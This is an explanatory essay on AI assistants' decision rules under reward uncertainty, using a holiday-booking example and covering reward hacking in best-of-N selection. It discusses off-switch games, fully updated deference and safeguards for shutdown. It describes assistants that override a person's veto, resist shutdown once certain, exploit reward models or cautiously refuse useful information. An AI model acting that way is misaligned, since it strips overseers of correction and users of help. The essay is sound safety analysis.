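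Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes this worse, because it favours answers that the ensemble overrates. When the errors have thin enough tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner among $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Here $v$ bounds the spread of the mean score's error, and for bell-shaped errors it is simply the variance. This is what the formulas give for ten models with $\sigma = 1$ and 512 answers, leaving aside errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally:

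| Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent models | Average disagreement (variance) | Limit on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 3.37 |

Disagreement falls as the danger rises. A variance penalty based on disagreement is therefore weakest when the ensemble is least reliable.

You can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Averaging, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement all leave the extra point in place.

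Developers need outside evidence of quality, but that evidence can mislead them too. If they check the ensemble against one stronger judge, they can't distinguish that judge's mistakes from an error shared by every model. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks whose errors are independent, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. Training on an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But if the models share a bias, training approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead.

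Spread is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. They report earlier findings that using the lowest score can do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its errors are correlated. This makes sense, because the lowest score depends on a single model and discards the other scores.

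### Choosing the best of 512 answers

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. Accuracy often rises with $N$ at first and then falls, because the search finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reduces the scores of unusual answers to prevent this.

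They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. A poor prediction suggests that the answer is unlike those the network has seen, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The small network learned only from answers to the school problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$:

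| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the fall in accuracy on the school problems. On the harder tests, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most ordinary-looking answer, so caution helped there mainly by outweighing a bad reward model.

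Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked first, out of 1,000 answers, a long, wrong one that ignored the format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the penalty would carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning.

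A more accurate belief about quality could produce some of the same caution without any aversion to risk. Suppose the true quality of answers has mean 0 and variance 1. One answer scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 1.8 with an error variance of 0.5. If quality and error both follow bell curves, an answer's expected quality is its score divided by one plus its error variance. That is 0.5 for the first answer and 1.2 for the second, so an assistant acting on the average would choose the second. The raw score is misleading because it isn't an average over an accurate belief, and subtracting a penalty is a rough way to correct it.

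Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a related penalty during training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers that exploited the reward model lay far from ordinary ones in its internal representation. They penalise that distance and prove that, within this representation, the penalty is equivalent to pessimism about rewards. They prefer it to the usual word-by-word limits on drift, which they say can be strict enough to prevent real improvements.

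Some evidence also suggests that caution can backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B directly on recorded comparisons, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from its starting point. They then trained each version further to score well with an ensemble of three smaller reward models, while tracking its true accuracy on school maths problems. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking rose from 31.1 with the weakest penalty to 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

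Those three numbers are weak grounds for a general lesson because they come from one model family and a fragile measure. The measure adds up how far the reward model's score outgrew true accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The gap was negative for most of training, and in one run it reached −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues suggest the result arose because the stronger penalty makes answers less varied, but the three versions were almost equally varied before the second stage. The same setting also determined how tightly the second stage limited drift, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. Developers often assume that cautious early training makes later training safer, and the result is a good reason to test that assumption.

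### Where is zero?

A worst-case rule can change its choice when only a zero point moves, as the earlier example of adding 100 to A's rewards showed. Some other cautious rules share this weakness. Suppose we subtract 30 from every reward under B, perhaps because someone who wants the sea is having a terrible year whichever trip they take. The person's preferences between trips and the regrets stay the same under both A and B.

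| Booking | Reward under A | New reward under B | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | −50 | −50 | 30 |
| Sea | −20 | −20 | −20 | 30 |
| Town | 3 | −27 | −27 | 7 |

Under the worst-case rule, the assistant now books the sea, even though it is 90% sure that the person wants the mountains. The average still favours the mountains by 4 points. CVaR over the worst 20% still favours the town, but CVaR over the worst 10% switches to the sea. A variance penalty also switches to the sea when $\lambda$ is above about 0.25.

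To avoid this in their planner, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured rewards against a reference point. We could likewise measure each trip against a default trip, fixing the default's value at zero under every candidate. But this gives the default a large advantage. Under the worst-case rule, the assistant books whichever of the town, the mountains or the sea is the default. If the mountains are the default, for example, the town is worth −7 under A and 23 under B, and the sea is worth −30 and 30, so both have a worst case below the mountains' zero.

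This bias can be reasonable when the default is what would happen without the assistant. Someone who has already booked a trip to the mountains may want a cautious assistant to leave the booking alone unless a change is clearly an improvement. A default that a programmer chose for convenience has no such justification.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting position, its average behaviour on the training map, and the range of routes available. The training average worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the old one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* tests a version that measures rewards against a human demonstrator's. In one small world where the demonstrator had avoided red squares, the version based on absolute rewards still took a short cut through one, since white squares might be bad too. With no weight on the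 mean, the version measured against the demonstrator avoided red squares entirely.

Minimax regret avoids the problem because it compares each trip with the best one under the same candidate. It still needs a common scale for A and B, and its choice can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the travel agent adds a climbing expedition worth 40 under A and −1,000 under B. The town's largest regret rises to 37 while the mountains' stays at 30, so the assistant switches from the town to the mountains, even though it would never book the expedition.

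### Safe and useless

Cautious rules can also lead an assistant to choose a safe option that helps nobody. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. If the town were not an option, a worst-case holiday assistant would leave the person at home, for a reward of 0, rather than accept a one-in-a-million chance of the wrong trip.

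Giving some weight to the mean helps and can even improve the worst cases. In one navigation task, Javed and colleagues trained a robot on CVaR alone. Training became unstable, and the resulting policy did worse on both the mean and CVaR than one that gave the mean a weight of 0.2.

Another answer is to be cautious only until better information arrives. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a robot in a small grid world collects a batch of the environments it meets, then asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each one. It chooses the question it expects to be most informative. While it is still uncertain, it plans for the worst case in a sample of reward functions or subtracts a variance penalty. As the sampled functions come to agree, both rules approach planning for the mean, so the robot becomes less cautious without anyone changing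 the rule.

This works because the person's answers affect which functions appear in the sample. With a strict worst-case rule over a fixed set, an answer that might be wrong doesn't help. Even if the reply is 99.9% reliable, A and B both remain possible, so the assistant still books the town and has no reason to ask.

### Turning down free information

A cautious assistant may even avoid free information. Good's theorem says that free information never lowers expected utility, but it doesn't cover rules that give extra weight to bad cases. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that such rules can make an agent avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Agents that dislike having imprecise probabilities can do the same.

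Suppose the holiday assistant uses CVaR over the worst 20% and is 90% sure of A. It can look for hiking gear in the person's old purchases. It has an 80% chance of finding some if A is true and a 20% chance if B is true. If it doesn't look, it books the town.

If it looks and finds hiking gear, its belief in A rises to about 97%. CVaR then favours the mountains, with a score of about 6. If it finds nothing, its belief falls to about 69% and it books the town. These are the possible results of looking:

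| What happens | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| It finds gear and correctly books the mountains | 72% | 10 |
| It finds gear and wrongly books the mountains | 2% | −20 |
| It finds nothing and books the town | 26% | 3 |

The worst 20% of these cases consists of the 2% worth −20 and another 18% worth 3, so their average is 0.7. Booking the town without looking scores 3, so the assistant refuses to look, even though looking would raise its expected reward from 3 to about 7.6. An assistant that acts on expected reward would look, because looking raises its expected reward from 7 to about 7.6.

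The assistant refuses to look because its present and future choices conflict. If it found the hiking gear, it would take a risk that it now considers too large. It could avoid this conflict by choosing a complete plan before it looks and then sticking to it. Looking could then do no harm, because the plan could always ignore the evidence. In this example, the best plan by the assistant's own rule does ignore the evidence, so the assistant looks, finds the gear and books the town anyway.

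A referee suggested a simpler response to Neth, which is not to build assistants with such rules. Neth considers this reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and may want an assistant that chooses as they would. An assistant can meet part of that wish if its reward function includes the person's dislike of bad holidays. If the wrong trip is worth −80 to them, an assistant that is 90% sure they prefer the town books it, but when it can look through their old purchases first, it does so and books the mountains if it finds hiking gear.

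## What if the belief itself is wrong?

Suppose the holidaymaker wants to stay at home this year and would hate any trip. Changing the decision rule won't help an assistant whose belief covers only A and B. At 50% belief in A, it books the town whether it acts on the average or uses the worst-case rule, because the town is worth 3 under both candidates. If it uses full Bayesian planning, it asks "mountains or sea?" and books whichever the person reluctantly names. Its belief is *misspecified*, which means that it rules out the truth or is wrong about how people's behaviour reveals what they want.

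### The best-looking of ten hotels

Suppose an assistant has to choose one of ten hotels. Their true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each hotel's rating differs from its true value by a random error of the same typical size. On average, the highest-rated hotel has a rating of about 2.2 but a true value of about 1.1. High ratings come partly from quality and partly from lucky errors, so picking the highest selects for both. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the *optimiser's curse*.

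A correct prior removes the disappointment. Since quality and error vary equally, the assistant should expect each hotel to be worth half its rating. It still picks the same hotel, but it expects 1.1 and on average gets 1.1. An assistant that treats ratings as exact expects 2.2. Suppose the person already knows a hotel worth 1.5, and the top rating is 2.2. The assistant with the correct prior books the familiar hotel, while the one that treats ratings as exact books the top-rated hotel, which is worth about 1.1. Both maximise expected reward, so the fault is in the second assistant's belief that ratings are exact.

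The assistant also needs to know what kind of errors to expect, and a small mistake about this does more damage when it searches more widely. Suppose it searches 1,000 hotels whose ratings all have the same kind of error. The top hotel has a rating of about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. If one rating in a hundred is instead fraudulent and ten points too high, the top rating is almost always one of the ten or so fraudulent ones, and that hotel is worth only about 1.1. An assistant that halves every rating but doesn't know about the fraud expects about 6. An assistant that knew about it could discount the suspicious ratings and still get about 2.3. Among ten hotels the fraud would hardly matter, because 90% of the time none of the ratings would be fraudulent.

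### Letting the person say no

A person who can veto a plan could catch some of these mistakes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot has a reason to allow a veto. The robot has a plan whose value to the person, $U$, may be positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

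If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

The first number is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Suppose the holiday assistant is 90% sure of A and plans to book the mountains. If the person vetoes the booking, they stay at home, which is worth 0. Booking outright has an expected reward of 7. Allowing a veto raises it to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the person stops the trip in the one case in ten where it would be worth −20.

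People also veto good plans and approve bad ones. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.9(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.1e \times 20 \;=\; 9 - 11e$$

which is more than 7 only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18%. The limit depends heavily on the belief:

| Belief in A | Best result without the person | Result of deferring | Deferring is better if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
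| 50% | 0 (stay at home) | $5 - 15e$ | 33% |
| 90% | 7 (book) | $9 - 11e$ | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 (book) | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | 2% |
| 100% | 10 (book) | $10 - 10e$ | Never |

An assistant that is wrongly certain of A calculates that it has nothing to gain from deferring, and that any chance of a mistaken veto is a reason not to defer. It books the mountains even if the person wants the sea. The rule is the same in every row, so the failure comes from the belief.

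Reluctance to defer can be reasonable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

Their calculations for fallible people assumed a bell-curve belief and a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. It models a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has exactly the opposite goal, with separate error rates for good plans and bad ones. In the holiday example, someone who approves everything without reading it leaves the assistant with 7, the same as booking outright. Someone who never approves a bad trip but vetoes a quarter of the good ones leaves it with 6.75. By this calculation, the assistant has more reason to bypass a fussy supervisor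 than a careless one.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an assistant must represent its uncertainty to defer to a fallible person. In 1,000 simulations, they had an assistant estimate a person's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons, using each of four methods. One method produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the assistant using it never deferred. The other three kept some measure of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, even though two of them used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if replying takes any effort, an assistant with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes.

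Their condition is necessary but not sufficient. An assistant that is carefully uncertain between A and B still makes no allowance for a person who wants to stay at home. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which has the same main result, asks whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring.

### When there is nothing left to learn

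Uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to defer, but learning removes uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. For example, an AI system might give equal probability to three goals. When it starts pursuing the first, its programmers move to shut it down, so it infers that the first goal was wrong. If no compromise does well on both remaining goals, and people will pursue the right one themselves, shutting down is better than guessing.

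But the system might expect to do even better by staying on, finding out which goal is right and pursuing it. Once it has learned everything it can, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. A system that foresees this may have a reason to resist shutdown from the start. The system averages over any uncertainty that no evidence could resolve and acts on a fixed mean reward.

In the holiday example, the assistant takes a reliable veto of the mountains as proof that the person wants the sea. If it respects the veto, the person stays at home, so deferring is worth 9 overall. If it treats the veto only as evidence and books the sea, the policy is worth 10. The second policy is better for the person if A or B is true. But if they wanted to stay at home, they veto one trip they would hate and the assistant books another. Full Bayesian planning doesn't prevent this, because it plans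 only to find out which of A and B is true.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about the objection. Russell replied that the objection assumes a terrible prior, which gives zero probability to nearly everything people might want. A system with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it could still learn. Observing is itself an action that people might not want, so the system should ask if it is unsure whether they would allow it. Russell added that if the prior excludes the true reward function but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value.

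Yudkowsky answered that a system stops gathering evidence when it no longer expects the evidence to be worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that for any learning rule we know how to write down, the mean reward at that point will be far from what people value. Nobody would need to correct a system with a perfect rule, but the system would refuse correction even if its rule were wrong, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

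According to the post, the main question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell is right that the objection depends on a bad belief, and that uncertainty helps while the truth is still among the candidates. His 99.9% figure is less convincing, because it holds if the error is small at the outcome the system chooses, but a powerful search tends to find outcomes where the error is large. In the hotel example, fraud in only 1% of the ratings halved the value of the assistant's choice.

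In a more recent defence, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a shutdown request, especially an urgent one, gives a system strong evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. A system that cares about the outcome should then want to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He thinks anyone who expects an AI system to continue after an emphatic warning needs to explain why it would be so confused, or care so little about what people want.

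This demand is fair, and it challenges arguments that treat the person's request as irrelevant. But a misspecified belief is one possible explanation. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate that starts with zero probability stays at zero no matter how strongly people object.

### When "no" might mean "yes"

Neth argues that an assistant may refuse to defer even if its belief includes the truth. One reason is that it may not value learning. Neth says this can happen if the assistant follows a risk-sensitive rule or isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system should give some probability to updating incorrectly. It can then be rational for the system to turn down free information.

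The other reason is that answers can mislead. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking has an expected value of 40. Deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice has an expected value of 40.5, because she would reject the hotel in the one case in ten where she dislikes it. But Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the answer Rob receives is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, deferring has an expected value of $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob should book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

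Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem about free information, but the theorem doesn't require him to defer, because deferring means obeying the answer as well as hearing it. Rob was so confident that Alice would like the hotel that, with a 2% error rate, he still expects it to be worth about 2.8 after she says no, so he could listen to her answer and book it anyway.

If Rob's prior is sensible, this may be what Alice would want on reflection. But the off-switch game was supposed to help because designers find it hard to specify the right reward function. Neth points out that they may find it just as hard to specify the right prior, and that a single failure to defer could be disastrous if the action is irreversible.

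Defenders could reply that most people's answers are reliable enough most of the time. That supports using assistance games, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will shut down when it should. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will do so under certain demanding conditions. For example, the person must never request shutdown needlessly, and the agent must know what the person has observed, because a veto from someone who has just seen a storm warning means something different from a veto from someone who hasn't.

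There is also a good argument against unconditional obedience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives a robot an order each round and sometimes chooses badly. The robot's actions don't affect what it learns, so acting on the average is optimal if its model is right. In that case, a robot that acts on the average does at least as well in expectation as one that obeys every order, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

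A robot whose model of a person's values leaves out features the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often and still does better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a richer model and approximations that err towards obedience.

One such approximation is the reward function that best fits the orders, with no prior. A robot using this estimate is more likely to obey a first order than one using any other estimate, and misjudging how often the person errs doesn't change what it does. This is consistent with the finding that robots using single estimates never defer, because the two robots make different decisions. Benavoli's robot already has its estimate when it decides whether to consult the person, whereas Milli's robot hears the order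 first and then looks for the reward function that makes that order most likely. Without a prior, it will choose a reward function under which the order is a good idea, if one exists.

### When more data make the belief worse

Suppose a person wants a trip to the sea, but 60% of the time they click the first listing on a travel website without looking. The mountains are always listed first, so 60% of their clicks are for the mountains. Their assistant knows that people make mistakes but not that listing order matters. It assumes this person clicks the trip they want 60% of the time and the other trip 40% of the time.

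Each click on the mountains then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and each click on the sea divides them by 1.5. After 60 clicks on the mountains and 40 on the sea, the assistant's belief in A has risen from 50% to 99.97%. Its forecasts are also perfect, because it expects 60% of clicks to be for the mountains and 60% are. If the person now tries to veto a mountain trip, deferring is better only if they decide wrongly less than 0.06% of the time. The assistant thinks they are wrong 40% of the time, so it books the trip anyway.

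Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe this kind of error in general terms. Let $R^*$ be the person's true reward function, $g$ the way it really produces behaviour, and $f$ the learner's model of that process. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Here, the learner's model $f$ predicts the same behaviour under A that $g$ produces under B. More data make the learner surer of that behaviour, but don't correct $f$. Skalse and Abate work out how much the two models can differ before the learned reward function is seriously wrong. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, including for the Boltzmann model.

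Irrational behaviour isn't necessarily a problem if the assistant understands it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated person was too short-sighted to notice a large, distant reward, so they went for a smaller one nearby. An assistant using the Boltzmann model would infer that they didn't value the distant reward much more than the near one.

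Learning the person's mistakes and values together is difficult because different combinations can explain the same behaviour. The forum post *Policy Alignment* summarises work by Stuart Armstrong showing that, with the right assumptions about irrationality, we can attribute any values to a person. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem when there is only one dataset to learn from.

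Other kinds of evidence can help when the prior is wrong. If the website listed the two trips in random order, this person would click on the sea trip 70% of the time, and even an assistant that knew nothing about listing order would reach the right answer. However, someone has to suspect that order matters before they would think to shuffle the trips.

Milli and colleagues propose that a robot check its own model. A robot using the best-fitting reward function should nearly always obey a first order, so if it disobeys, it is probably missing features and should defer. A check like this can't detect a wrong model that predicts behaviour perfectly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines an assistant whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The assistant passes a test of whether it can predict the person's choices, then takes the bad action every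 time.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the prior

Carey uses a small game to compare a robot that decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown instruction with one that must obey. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as 54. The robot then prefers the risky action whatever the person says.

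A 5% chance of losing 50 lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected result. A shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty robot can ignore it. If the robot must obey the button, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the robot starts on the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9.

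Adjusting the robot's rewards is less reliable. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. If the reward exactly compensates the robot for what it gives up, small side benefits can determine its behaviour. Carey recommends a small override module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system must have a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to interfere with it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

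Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving a shutdown instruction *lexical priority*. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. A penalty of 100 for disobeying wouldn't stop an assistant that wrongly values its plan at 1,000, but lexical priority would. The priority has to depend on what the person has said, or the assistant would prefer being off even when nobody had asked it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues say this is hard to learn from comparisons, so designers would probably have to build it in. Designers would also have to decide how to treat small probabilities. An assistant that gave strict priority to its chance of complying would abandon any task to raise that chance from 99.98% to 99.99%.

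Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they have no preference for staying on longer. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to make each possible run length about equally likely and to collect nearly as many coins as possible at each length.

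This approach doesn't require a correct belief about what people want, but Thorstad objects that it makes the agents less useful. Even if three more steps would let an agent collect far more coins, it still chooses the shorter run about half the time, and it loses more when the longer run offers more coins. He compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay tax because they would be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. The agent ignores how its actions affect the length of time it can be useful, just as that person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail.

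*Policy Alignment* suggests judging the assistant's actions by the person's own beliefs as well as their values. If the assistant is sure a plan is good but the person is sure it is terrible, the assistant would not carry it out. In the comments, one reader objected that an assistant that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy a ticket even if the person thinks it's a waste of money. The author replied that people would approve of the purchase if they had reason to trust the assistant's beliefs about lottery tickets. The assistant would still rely on its own prior, though less, because it has to infer what the person believes.
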